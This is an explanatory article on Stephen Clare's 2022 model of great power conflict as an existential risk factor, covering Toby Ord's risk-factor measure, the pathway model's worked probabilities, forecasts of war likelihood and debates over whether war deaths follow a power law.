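# Stephen Clare on great power conflict as an existential risk factor

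## What a risk factor is, and why war was treated as one before 2022

Great power conflict is rivalry, and at worst war, between the world's most powerful states. Researchers who study threats to human survival worry about it mainly because it makes other dangers worse. States that expect a war spend heavily on weapons whose effects they poorly understand. If war comes, they may use those weapons. States that distrust one another also struggle to agree on rules for pandemics or new technology. In February 2022 Stephen Clare published a model of this process on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Clare splits the process into chains of events and assigns probabilities to most of them. The model builds chiefly on a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and talks by Brian Tse and Dani Nedal.

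An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, in total or from one named cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the academic study of the subject to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which defined existential risk in similar terms. The paper itself adopts a shorter definition from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include disasters that leave people alive. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord described two such disasters, a collapse that damages the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for ever, and a totalitarian regime that permanently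 controls the whole world. The requirement that the loss be permanent excludes even very large disasters. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, some 3% of the world's population, but falls well outside the definition because the survivors rebuilt.

There is no agreed list of great powers. Clare uses the term for states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals, and he picks four. When he wrote, the United States accounted for nearly 39% of the world's military spending and kept more than 700 bases in over 80 countries. China came next with about 13% and had recently opened its first overseas base, in Djibouti. Clare includes India for its potential, since its economy has grown by at least 4% in most years since the 1980s and at that pace would be the world's second largest by 2100. He concedes that Russia's inclusion is arguable. It accounted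 for 3.1% of world military spending and had a relatively small economy, but it also had a very large nuclear arsenal and a record of using force beyond its borders.

Earlier speakers chose different lists of great powers. Brian Tse, in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a 2018 talk at EA Global in London, counted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Britain and France but not India. Dani Nedal, in *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, started from the same five states, as the original nuclear powers, but expected the list to need additions within five to fifteen years. One reader of Clare's post pointed out that if most of the danger lies in weapons that do not exist yet, the important states are those able to build them. Britain, France and Israel might then belong on the list, and Russia's present arsenal would count for less.

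### Smoking and war

An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe by making other dangers worse. Tse compared it to smoking, which raises the chance of dying from lung cancer or heart disease. Great power conflict could likewise make several different ends to humanity more likely. In Tse's direct example, a nuclear war fills the sky with smoke, temperatures fall and mass starvation follows. In the less obvious one, rival states race to develop advanced AI and cut back on safety research to get there first. Tse cited India as a precedent for the race, since it developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China.

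Risk factors have causes of their own. A lower tobacco tax leads more people to smoke, and some new technologies could similarly make great powers more likely to fight. Tse's example was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. If either China or India tried it alone, the other would feel the results and might treat them as a hostile act. Rivalry also speeds up the development of dangerous technology, so the two can reinforce each other.

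The evidence on war is much weaker than the evidence on smoking. Epidemiologists know how much smoking raises the death rate because they have followed very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, with or without a war before it, so every figure for the size of this risk factor is somebody's judgement. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Ord's book, describes the problem as estimating causal effects with little or no precedent, and finds no answer to it in the chapter.

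The surveys that Tse cited show why a separate concept of a risk factor was useful. In a 2015 poll of 50 experts on international relations, the median estimate was a 5% chance that a nuclear conflict between great powers would kill at least 80 million people within twenty years. Such a war would be at least as deadly as the Second World War, but humanity would very probably survive it. Academics at a conference in Oxford put the chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction during the century at 1%. A researcher who considered only direct extinction would treat great power war as a modest nuclear risk, and would miss any effect that a war, or the fear of one, has on other existential risks.

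Nedal, who taught nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University, explained more fully how that indirect harm arises. Suppose two states could both gain from a treaty on biological research. In calm times, each mainly considers whether the treaty leaves it better off. When rivalry is intense, each also considers whether the other gains more, since a rival may later use even a small advantage against it. Fewer deals then satisfy both states, and if the rivalry is intense enough, none does, even though a deal would still have made both safer. Nedal concluded that leaders who think about the distant future may worry more about relative gains and so be less willing to cooperate, which is awkward for people who urge leaders to think that way.

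Tension does not always have this effect, though, and Nedal's history includes a counterexample. Experts in the 1950s and 1960s expected 20 or 30 countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Only nine have them, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, even while preparing for war with each other, worked together to limit their spread.

### Ord's measure

Ord wanted to make the idea of a risk factor precise enough to put a number on it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the podcast of a careers-advice organisation, he asked listeners to imagine a button that guarantees a century without great power war. The contribution of great power war is the difference that pressing the button would make:

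contribution of the factor = total existential risk with the factor at its present level − total existential risk with the factor at its lowest possible level

Suppose, for illustration, that total existential risk over the century is 20% and comes from three dangers. Ruling out great power war would reduce the risk from each, though by different amounts.

| Danger (invented figures) | Risk as things stand | Risk with no great power war |
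|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 9.5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 6% | 5.5% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 2% |
| Total | 20% | 17% |

Great power war then contributes 3 percentage points. Those points are already included in the 20%, spread over the three rows, so adding them as a fourth row would give 23% and count the same catastrophes twice. The contribution of great power war also depends on which risks have already been removed. If nuclear weapons had already been abolished, total risk would be 16%, and ruling out great power war would lower it by only 1 point, to 15%. Ord accepts that the contributions of different risks and risk factors overlap, and that nobody should expect them to sum to the total.

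Ord presents his figures as guesses. He puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and thinks about a tenth of that risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. That tenth is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. In *The Precipice* he writes that this is more than most of the specific risks in the book contribute, and he considers it safe to say that great power war contributes more than all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, combined. His guess for climate change as a risk factor was lower, between about 0.1% and 1%.

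Ord's estimate of a tenth covers the threat of war as well as the wars that might happen. When he explained it to 80,000 Hours, he pointed to closer international cooperation and less building of weapons. A world free of the threat of war would have both, even in decades when no war would have broken out anyway. His examples included the Cold War, a conflict without open war between the great powers. A model that counts only the consequences of actual fighting measures something narrower, even if it arrives at a similar number.

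In Ord's view, a risk factor can have such a large indirect effect if it is widespread and worsens a danger that is already big. One disaster happening to follow another would not explain the effect, because if two independent events each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. Ord puts the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten over the century, so anything that makes that danger a tenth worse adds about a percentage point, far more than the whole risk from asteroids. The size of a risk factor therefore depends heavily on the size of the risks it worsens, and someone who thinks Ord's figure for AI is much too high should probably lower Ord's figure for war as well.

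Ord wanted a common scale because he had noticed that effective altruists admired people who worked on asteroids, as if they had found the central problem, but regarded people who tried to calm relations between the United States and China as doing something else. Measured in percentage points of existential risk, great power conflict is a larger problem than asteroids. But Ord also called the idea of a risk factor dangerous. Nearly everything societies value, including education, affects existential risk in some way, so people can use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Great power war is a stronger candidate than most because its estimated contribution is large, though donors cannot infer from this whether money can reduce it.

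Ord made his estimate of a tenth in calmer times. *The Precipice* described war between great powers within the decade as "almost unthinkable", but warned that a century is a long time. About four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms control.

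### From a guess to a model

Clare has a master's degree in natural resource sciences, and he wrote in 2022 that he had no academic background in international relations or conflict studies. While working at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, he read several book-length reviews of the literature, spoke to about 20 experts and wrote a long report that was the basis for the 2022 posts. He finished the report in August 2021, but the EA Forum's *Great power conflict* entry dates it 29 November 2021. He has also worked at the Forethought Foundation and the Centre for International Governance Innovation. According to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, he now oversees its research processes and programmes.

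Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* already treats such conflict as a risk factor, and describes five ways rivalry could lead to catastrophe. Two of them, a failure to cooperate against other threats and a disaster with a new technology, don't require a war. To estimate the risk from these routes, Clare combined his own estimates for each step, then calibrated the result against the few other attempts to estimate the long-term risk. Ord's guess was one of the few in print, so Clare probably used it. If he did, a later match between Clare's total and Ord's only weakly supports either estimate.

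Clare had two main reasons for examining war through other dangers rather than treating it as a single threat with a single probability. The first is historical. Past wars have killed millions, but none came close to ending humanity or causing civilisation to collapse worldwide, and recovery has been surprisingly fast. The two world wars are not visible on a graph of world population. Clare later added a finding by the economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, who compared districts of Vietnam and found no robust effect of American bombing on poverty, literacy or population density by 2002. For a future war to be an existential threat, its scale, strategies or weapons would have to differ dramatically from those of past wars, and anyone who claims it would be one has to explain the mechanism.

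Past recoveries from war are only limited evidence that humanity would recover from a much larger one. Vietnam rebuilt while most of the world was intact, and Clare agrees that recovery from a war ten or thirty times deadlier than the Second World War would take much longer. The record is also short for the most dangerous weapons. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for some 2,000 centuries, which is good evidence that natural risks are low, but Ord stresses that we have no comparable record of surviving the risks people have created. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and the weapons that worry Clare most have not been invented. The history of war therefore supports Clare's demand for a specific mechanism linking war to existential catastrophe, but it does not rule one out.

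Calling war a risk factor leaves open the possibility that it could kill everyone directly. Clare's model includes an extinction-level war, and the same event can be a direct risk in one causal chain and a risk factor in another. However, Ord knew of no established scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war with the arsenals of 2020 to human extinction, so much of the case that war raises existential risk rests on indirect routes.

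Clare's other reason is that a change in the chance of war changes several risks at once. If the United States and China became less likely to fight, they would find it easier to cooperate on other global problems, and their armed forces would be less likely to deploy an untested weapon in desperation. This would also lower the chance of nuclear war, of a victor permanently imposing its rule on the world, and of a second disaster striking a world still weakened by the first. An analyst who studied each danger separately would see a small improvement in each and could easily overlook the common cause.

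## The February 2022 model: from rivalry to catastrophe

Clare set out these effects in the 3 February 2022 post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. It keeps the five pathways of the Founders Pledge report, each a chain of steps from tension or war to an existential catastrophe. The pathways are failed cooperation, a disaster with new technology, nuclear war, a victor that imposes its values for ever, and a war that weakens civilisation just before another disaster. Clare built the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that accepts ranges as well as single numbers. Each step has a probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the risk from that pathway. Clare expected further research to change some of the inputs by a factor of ten.

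### Tension without war

Clare defines international tension as a shared worry about imminent conflict, which can itself help to start a war. He measures it using his own estimate of the chance of war, rather than possible proxies such as the number of vetoes in the UN Security Council or the share of the world economy spent on armed forces. Tension matters even if no war follows, as nuclear history shows. The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but missile submarines, intercontinental missiles and the spread of the bomb to other countries came later, while the two superpowers feared each other.

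Tension makes cooperation harder. The United States and Russia reportedly held up talks on a strong treaty about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Clare expects similar trouble cooperating on pandemics, climate change and new technology, but he is unsure how much it matters, because countries that set policy independently are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. Covid-19, for example, might have been worse if every government had adopted policies like those of the United States.

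Tension also speeds up work on dangerous weapons, including military AI. Leaders who expect a war will make large and risky investments to get ahead, and the weapons they build can go off by accident, as nuclear weapons nearly did several times during the Cold War. But the same leaders will also pay for defences. Tension could make the world safer if those defences prevented more harm than the new weapons caused.

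Clare left the cooperation pathway out of the Guesstimate model because he was too uncertain about it to give it a number. His Founders Pledge report had put numbers on it six months earlier, and found that most of the risk came from failed cooperation and emerging technology. The 2022 total therefore excludes one of the two sources of risk he had considered most important.

### Nuclear war

For a great power war to become a nuclear catastrophe, a state must first use nuclear weapons. No state has done so in war since 1945, and newer technology may make these weapons useless by late this century. The resulting fires must then lift enough smoke to cause a nuclear winter, several years of cold and drought in which most crops fail. Finally, the famine must kill everyone or ruin civilisation beyond recovery.

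Clare started from researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. She set the threshold at 50 million tonnes of smoke and expected about 31 million. Cold War studies had predicted far more, but they assumed larger arsenals and heavy attacks on cities. Rodriguez expected both sides to aim first at missile silos and bases, which are mostly surrounded by cropland and grassland, with much less to burn. She did not adjust her estimate for doubts about the climate research. Critics dispute both the amount of smoke and the way the models treat clouds, so Clare lowered the figure to perhaps 5%.

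Six months after Clare's post, a study in the journal *Nature Food* examined the worst case. According to Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict*, the study found that a full-scale war could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cut global calorie production by up to 90%. More than 5 billion people would starve, but roughly 3 billion would still be alive. The study therefore strengthens the case that nuclear war could be the worst disaster in history, but it doesn't show that such a war would be an existential catastrophe.

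### Weapons that nobody has invented

Within a few years, nuclear weapons greatly increased the damage a war could do, and Clare asks whether another invention could do the same. He uses a measure by the historian Ian Morris, war-making capacity, which combines the number of fighters a society can field, the force and range of their weapons, and their speed, defences and supplies. Morris gives the West 0.5 points in 1800, 5 in 1900 and 250 in 2000, a tenfold increase in the nineteenth century and a fiftyfold increase in the twentieth. Morris calls the fiftyfold figure a guesstimate, but Clare points out that even if it is five times too high, capacity still grew tenfold.

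These scores are a rough guide to what a future war could do. Clare reproduces Muehlhauser's graph of them from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which explains that the scores are purely relative and cover only the leading societies of West and East at each date. The Eastern score rose just 12.5-fold in the twentieth century. A fiftyfold rise in capacity doesn't mean a war would kill fifty times as many people.

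Clare saw two ways the trend could continue. The twentieth century may have been an anomaly, in which case growth would slow. Or it may have been the start of a faster period, in which case another jump of the same size would require weapons at least ten times as destructive as thermonuclear warheads. A single jump is too little evidence to choose between them. Clare found such weapons hard to imagine, but a researcher in the 1930s who knew only mustard gas and machine guns would also have found thermonuclear warheads hard to imagine. The United States, China and Russia were together spending about $100 billion a year on military research and development. The lists of future weapons that Clare consulted ranged from AI and biotechnology to antimatter. He had no clear view on which mattered most, though he judged that there was not yet an arms race in military AI.

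Clare considers deliberate use of a weapon capable of ending humanity unlikely, because anyone who used it would die too. Accidental or desperate use is easier to imagine, and war makes both more likely. A weapon may behave differently in battle than it did in tests, and commanders who are about to lose a war may deploy an untested weapon even if they know it could go badly wrong.

The commenter weeatquince objected that deterrence gives states a reason to build such weapons. A government may want its enemies to believe that attacking it would destroy the world, and the easiest way to convince them is to build a system that would do so, even if its leaders hope never to use it. This motive makes such weapons more likely to be invented and also raises the risk in peacetime, when a deterrent has to be ready. Clare doesn't discuss it, which is a serious gap in his argument, though his ranges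 may be wide enough to allow for it.

### A worked example

Clare calculates the risk from new weapons twice, once for a century with a great power war and once for a century without one. The table shows his ranges next to illustrative single values, which are not his results. These values are 60% for invention and the midpoint of every other range.

| Step | No war: Clare's range | No war: illustration | War: Clare's range | War: illustration |
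|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative weapon | over 50% | 60% | over 50% | 60% |
| A state deploys it | 5–30% | 17.5% | 30–70% | 50% |
| Its deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 7.55% | 0.5–25% | 12.75% |
| All three steps | | 0.8% | | 3.8% |

In the post, Clare's best guess for the chance of a serious, direct great power conflict by 2100 was about 35%. Averaging the two cases with that weight gives the total risk from new weapons:

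0.35 × 3.8% + 0.65 × 0.8% ≈ 1.9%

If war were impossible, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 1.9% to 0.8%, because a new weapon can cause a catastrophe in peacetime. War therefore contributes about 1.1 percentage points.

Even the 1.1 points cover less than Ord's measure, which also removes the threat of war. Part of the 0.8% comes from weapons that rival states develop because they fear each other. Clare gives the same figure for invention whether or not a war occurs, so his numbers don't capture the effect of tension on weapons research, which he describes earlier in the post.

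Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model, partly because it has no feedback loops. A new weapon can make rivals more afraid, which leads to more weapons, or it can deter them and calm things down. A chain of probabilities that runs in one direction can't represent either process. Clare accepted the criticism and also thought the model explained too little about how a tense world differs from a calm one.

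The result also depends heavily on which value is used to represent each range. The midpoint of 0.5–25% is 12.75%, more than twenty-five times the bottom of the range. The geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top, is only 3.5%. For the range without war, it is 1.2%. Using these two geometric means, with the rest of the table unchanged, cuts the contribution of war from 1.1 points to about 0.3. No data can show whether the midpoint or the geometric mean is better, because the weapon in question doesn't exist.

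### A victor that never loses power

The winners of major wars have often set the international rules afterwards, and five of the Allied victors of 1945 still hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Clare worries that future technology could make such a settlement permanent. A victorious state could use surveillance to find dissidents early, and genetic engineering to make its people docile or its leaders long-lived. If AI systems governed, the rulers would never die. Clare thinks this value lock-in could be an existential catastrophe under any state, totalitarian or not, if the state's values were far from the best available.

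Clare thinks a great power war is very unlikely to lead to permanent global totalitarianism. He puts a 1% chance on a global totalitarian takeover after such a war, and a 1% chance on that takeover becoming permanent, with no variation in values anywhere and no hope of any. Together, these estimates give a 1 in 10,000 chance if a war occurs, or about 1 in 29,000 after allowing for the 35% chance of war.

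Clare returned to the subject in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to foreign enemies, opposition at home or the death of a leader. Clare argues that advanced AI could counter all three by giving one state a decisive military lead, exposing resistance early and pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies. He still puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus cites Clare's more specific figure of about 1 in 30,000 for a regime that controls the whole world indefinitely. This is close to the 2022 result, but it isn't limited to regimes that win a war.

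Althaus agrees that permanent control of the whole world is very unlikely, but thinks permanent control of part of it is much more likely, perhaps above 1%. Autocracies often cooperate, and they already account for perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world economy. Clare's 2022 figure doesn't include this outcome. Whether the outcome should be included depends on how much of humanity's future a regime would have to spoil for the loss to count as drastic, which the definition of an existential catastrophe doesn't specify.

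Lock-in also complicates the advice one might draw from the model. Suppose the leaders of one great power care more than their rivals about the distant future, and cut their military budget to reduce tension. War becomes less likely, but if it comes anyway, a worse state is more likely to win. Clare gives the example of the years before the Second World War. If the rise of fascism was inevitable, more British and American military spending would probably have been good in the long run, even if it had made war more likely.

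In the 2022 model, the benefit of making war less likely far outweighs the harm of making lock-in after a war more likely. With the illustrative figures above, lowering the chance of war from 35% to 34% reduces the risk from new weapons by about 0.03 percentage points, while doubling the chance of lock-in after a war adds only about 0.003 percentage points of risk. Lock-in would have to be roughly ten times as likely as Clare thought for the two effects to be similar in size.

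### A second disaster

A war could also leave the survivors too weak to withstand a later disaster. Clare put this risk at about 1 in 10,000 if a war occurs. The estimate is low because the war would have to make humanity extremely vulnerable without killing everyone, disasters that threaten the whole species are rare, and Clare expected recovery to be fairly quick.

He supported this with *What Is the Likelihood That Civilizational Collapse Would Directly Lead to Human Extinction?* (2020), in which Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive in scattered groups. If the fate of each group is independent of the others, then:

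chance of extinction = (chance that any one group dies out)^(number of groups)

With 80 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. Raising each group's chance to 99% raises the chance of extinction to 45%, though Rodriguez considered 99% too pessimistic for groups of that size. She also warned that the calculation understates the danger if a shock such as a nuclear winter can hit many groups at once.

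MichaelA, another commenter, objected that Clare had misused this work. Rodriguez asked only whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She explicitly set aside a second catastrophe, the risk Clare was estimating. She also set aside permanent stagnation and unrecoverable dystopia. Clare thanked MichaelA and promised to edit the post, but defended his optimism. Even after a war on that scale, he expected civilisation to stabilise somewhere within decades or centuries. Several million people might survive, perhaps in places as isolated as New Zealand, and each population would have its own chance to rebuild.

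MichaelA replied that a century of recovery is little comfort if humanity has to make critical decisions during that century. A society still in disarray might handle a dangerous new technology badly, or might recover its economy without recovering its political and moral progress. Clare conceded that he had assumed such decisions would come after civilisation had recovered, and that this was "pretty questionable". This concession matters more than the numbers about survivors because a war could do lasting damage even if it never came close to causing extinction, and the estimate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't include such damage.

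### The total

Clare puts the risk from all the pathways at 1–2% by 2100, with more than 99% of it coming from new weapons. He notes that this matches Ord's guess. The post describes the 1–2% both as the risk due to great power war and as the sum of all the risks that war affects. In the worked example, the first is 1.1 percentage points and the second is 1.9, so both fall within the range. In a later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare gave a wider range of 0.05–2% for existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century.

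If new weapons account for more than 99% of a total risk of at most 2%, everything else, including nuclear war, contributes less than 0.02%. The academics at the Oxford conference put the chance of extinction through nuclear war during the century at 1%, at least fifty times as high. Their figure covers nuclear wars of every kind, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. If they were right, nuclear war could matter about as much as all the weapons that nobody has invented yet. Clare argued that most of his estimates could change tenfold without affecting his main conclusions. New weapons would still be well ahead if the nuclear risk were ten times higher, but not if it were a hundred times higher.

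The academics also complained that the model omits smaller states. A rogue state could build weapons of mass destruction, and a regional quarrel can draw in the great powers, as one in the Balkans did in 1914. Clare left smaller states out mainly for practical reasons, but also because he thought most of the risk came from the great powers' direct dealings with one another. The model can still include a crisis like that of 1914 in its overall chance of war, but it doesn't account for a smaller state inventing a catastrophic weapon.

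Clare's 1–2% seems hard to reconcile with another figure in the same post, a 0.1–1% chance of an extinction-level war, one about 30 times as deadly as the Second World War that could kill everyone. MichaelA asked about the difference, and Clare did not answer in the thread. One reason for the difference is that the larger figure covers more outcomes, including accidents with new weapons, a collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny. The methods also differ. The pathway model starts from the weapons, while Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, later estimated the chance of an extinction-level war from how often wars break out and how their death tolls vary, without assuming any particular weapon. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would double-count a war that killed everyone with a new weapon.

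## How likely and how large a war: the inputs tested in 2022 and after

On 15 February 2022, twelve days after posting the pathway model, Clare published a second post on how likely a great power war is and how many people it might kill. He put the chance of such a war by 2100 at about 45%, up from about 35% in the pathway model. In the worked example of new weapons, the higher figure raises war's contribution from 1.1 to about 1.4 percentage points.

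### The chance of a great power war

Over the last few centuries the world has seen about two great power wars per century. Under the constant risk hypothesis, the annual chance of such a war has stayed at about 2% since 1945. The chance of no great power war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 would then be 0.98^77, or 21%, so humanity would have been lucky, but not astonishingly so. Under the durable peace hypothesis, great power war has become lastingly less likely since 1945. Clare assumed an 80% reduction, to 0.4% a year, which gives a 73% chance of 77 years without one.

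The best evidence for constant risk is that the way states deal with one another has changed little. They still compete without a world government, and their leaders still take gambles and make mistakes. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* makes the fullest case for this view, measured how often pairs of states that could plausibly fight each other exchanged fire. He found no clear trend since 1800, and on this measure the Cold War was more violent than any other period except the world wars.

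Clare's case for durable peace relied mostly on nuclear deterrence. Nuclear-armed rivals still get into crises, but these very rarely grow into wars. The exception is the small war between India and Pakistan in 1999. Trade also helps, and the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that growing trade between the United States and China had cut their chance of conflict by 27%. Clare suspected that this was too high, and noted that world trade stood at a record just before the First World War. He found the evidence that democracies don't fight each other surprisingly strong, but it doesn't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war, and it gives little reassurance about China or Russia.

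Clare then chose the weights he would give each hypothesis if he knew these arguments but not how long the peace had lasted. He gave 65% to constant risk and 35% to durable peace. He then updated these weights on the 77 years of peace using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Constant risk | Durable peace |
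|---|---|---|
| Weight before counting the peaceful years | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 years without a great power war | 21% | 73% |
| Product of the two | 0.137 | 0.257 |
| Weight afterwards | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of a great power war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |

The forecast is the average of the last row, using the new weights:

0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% ≈ 45%

Someone who began with 80% on constant risk would end at 55%, and someone who began with 40% would end at 35%. Clare thought even this range was probably too narrow.

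Counting the Korean War as a great power war could change the result more than any of these starting weights. The calculation assumes there has been no great power war since 1945, yet Clare describes the Korean War, in which American and Chinese soldiers fought each other until 1953, as the last war between great powers. The chance of exactly one such war in 77 years is 33% under constant risk and 23% under durable peace, so counting Korea would raise the weight on constant risk to 73% and the forecast to about 65%. Whether China was a great power in 1950 is arguable.

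However, the data behind Braumoeller's finding may hide a long-run fall in conflict. They come from the Correlates of War project, the standard record of conflicts since 1816, and a commenter on Clare's post pointed out that this record includes few states at the start. Before 1920, a state counted only if it had high-level diplomatic missions with Britain and France. The data therefore begin with 23 states, all European except the United States and Turkey, while a dataset with looser rules has about 135. The record also starts just after Europe had emerged from two decades of war into an unusually calm period. The commenter expected that a record covering the whole world, or starting a little earlier, would show a long-run fall in conflict.

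Statisticians also disagree about whether the pattern of wars has changed. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that the timing and size of wars between states fit a process that did not change over time. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports no evidence of a decline when the analysis uses raw war sizes.

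Two papers from 2026 give some evidence of a break, but neither dates it firmly. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) starts from an earlier estimate by Cunen, Hjort and Nygård that battle deaths changed in 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. Adding data on how often books use the word "anti-war" moves the best estimate to 1965. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks in 1913 and 1946, but its method favours dates near those the researchers supply, and they supplied 1914 and 1939. A standard method that was not given those dates found the same two breaks and several more.

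Most of this work concerns how many people wars kill, so it bears only indirectly on how often great powers fight. The date of any drop in the risk of great power war does affect Clare's forecast slightly. If the risk fell in 1965 rather than 1945, the twenty peaceful years in between would be luck under either hypothesis, and his forecast would rise from 45% to about 49%.

Five members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, discussed Clare's post and put the chance of a great power war this century at 23.5%. They considered the new incentives that nuclear weapons create and the likelihood of particular wars, such as one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Their estimate is slightly below the 27% that Clare's method would give someone certain of durable peace.

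Newer forecasts are hard to compare with Clare's because they cover other events and periods. By October 2025, 406 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered Stevens' *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021), and their combined forecast was 10%. That question covers only one pair of great powers. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 experts. More than 40% expected a world war among great powers within ten years, and 43% of those experts thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). The 40% is a share of experts, so it can't be read as the probability of a war. The share would be the same if four in ten thought war slightly more likely than not and everyone else thought it nearly impossible.

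### The chance of a war that kills everyone

Most wars are small. Half of the wars between states since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers, according to Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Braumoeller described this pattern with a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve:

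chance of a war with x battle deaths ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly the chance of a war reaching a given death toll falls as the toll rises. Braumoeller's results imply a value of about 1.5, at which a tenfold rise in the toll cuts the chance only to about a third. On his estimates, a given war has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing 30 million battle deaths, roughly twice as many as the Second World War, and at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion, the world's entire population.

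Clare doubled the 3 in 10,000 because wars also kill civilians, so a war could end humanity with far fewer than 8 billion battle deaths. He assumed wars of all kinds would keep breaking out at their historical rate of one every two years. For durable peace, he cut that rate by 80%, as before, and halved the chance that a war would escalate to extinction. He based the halving on his sense of the evidence about deterrence and changing norms, not on a formal model.

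| | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Wars expected in 77 years | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| Chance that a given war kills everyone | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| Weight | 35% | 65% |

0.35 × 2.3% + 0.65 × 0.23% ≈ 0.95%

Clare rounded this to 1%. By the same method he got about 8% for a war with twice the battle deaths of the Second World War.

More than four-fifths of the 1% comes from the constant risk hypothesis, which Clare thought less likely. In the durable peace column, he cut the rate of all wars by 80%, to one a decade, but his evidence for that cut concerned great powers. Clauset and colleagues note that the Correlates of War data contain 38 wars between states since 1946, so wars in general have not become that rare. Restoring the historical rate while keeping the lower chance of escalation would raise the total to about 1.5%.

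The Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, higher than Clare's figure of about 10%. They weren't sure whether the question covered only wars between great powers. If it did, their answer was inconsistent with the lower chance, 23.5%, that they gave for a great power war of any size. They gave a 0.1% chance of extinction from war, a tenth of Clare's figure, because they expected the power law not to hold for the largest wars and thought that killing everyone through war would be very hard. They were also unsure whether to count a war whose survivors died in a later disaster, or one fought with future technology.

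Metaculus forecasters also give a very large war a higher probability than Clare's model does. In September 2026, about 3,300 forecasters put the chance at 22% on *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which requires, among other conditions, that the war kill at least 10 million people. Clare's method gives roughly 15% for a war with 10 million battle deaths, over a period about three times as long. The Metaculus forecast was also 22% in April 2022, according to *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), although the time left before 2050 has since shrunk by more than four years.

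### Whether the power law reaches that far

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that the 1% doesn't account for how unlikely survivors would be to go on fighting once 90% of people had died. Clare had a similar doubt in the original post, where he found it hard to imagine the Second World War escalating until it killed every Australian farmer. He also disliked that Braumoeller's model draws the size of each war at random regardless of who is fighting, since a border dispute between China and India can plausibly grow much larger than one between Belize and Guatemala.

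In November 2022 Clare and Rani Martin re-examined the evidence that battle deaths follow a power law. Martin found six papers and one book that fitted a power law to battle deaths, with exponents from 1.35 to 1.74. If a war reaches the size of the Second World War, the chance that it causes 8 billion battle deaths is about 12% with an exponent of 1.35 and 1% with an exponent of 1.74. Only two of the papers tested other distributions, and both found some that also fitted the data. One was the lognormal, which allows for very large wars but makes the largest ones much less likely than a power law does. A power law also can't be exactly right, because it puts no upper limit on deaths even though the world's population is finite.

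The data alone can't show where the curve bends, so Clare and Martin looked for something that would stop a war from growing. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky had suggested that the public turns against a war as more of the population is drawn in, and that armies and alliances become too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin found neither limit fully convincing and concentrated on weapons. The Paraguayan War of the 1860s may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but no army of that time could have killed everyone on Earth. They argued that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and military AI have removed that technical limit. They concluded that wars have no upper bound, "not at 5%, nor at 90%".

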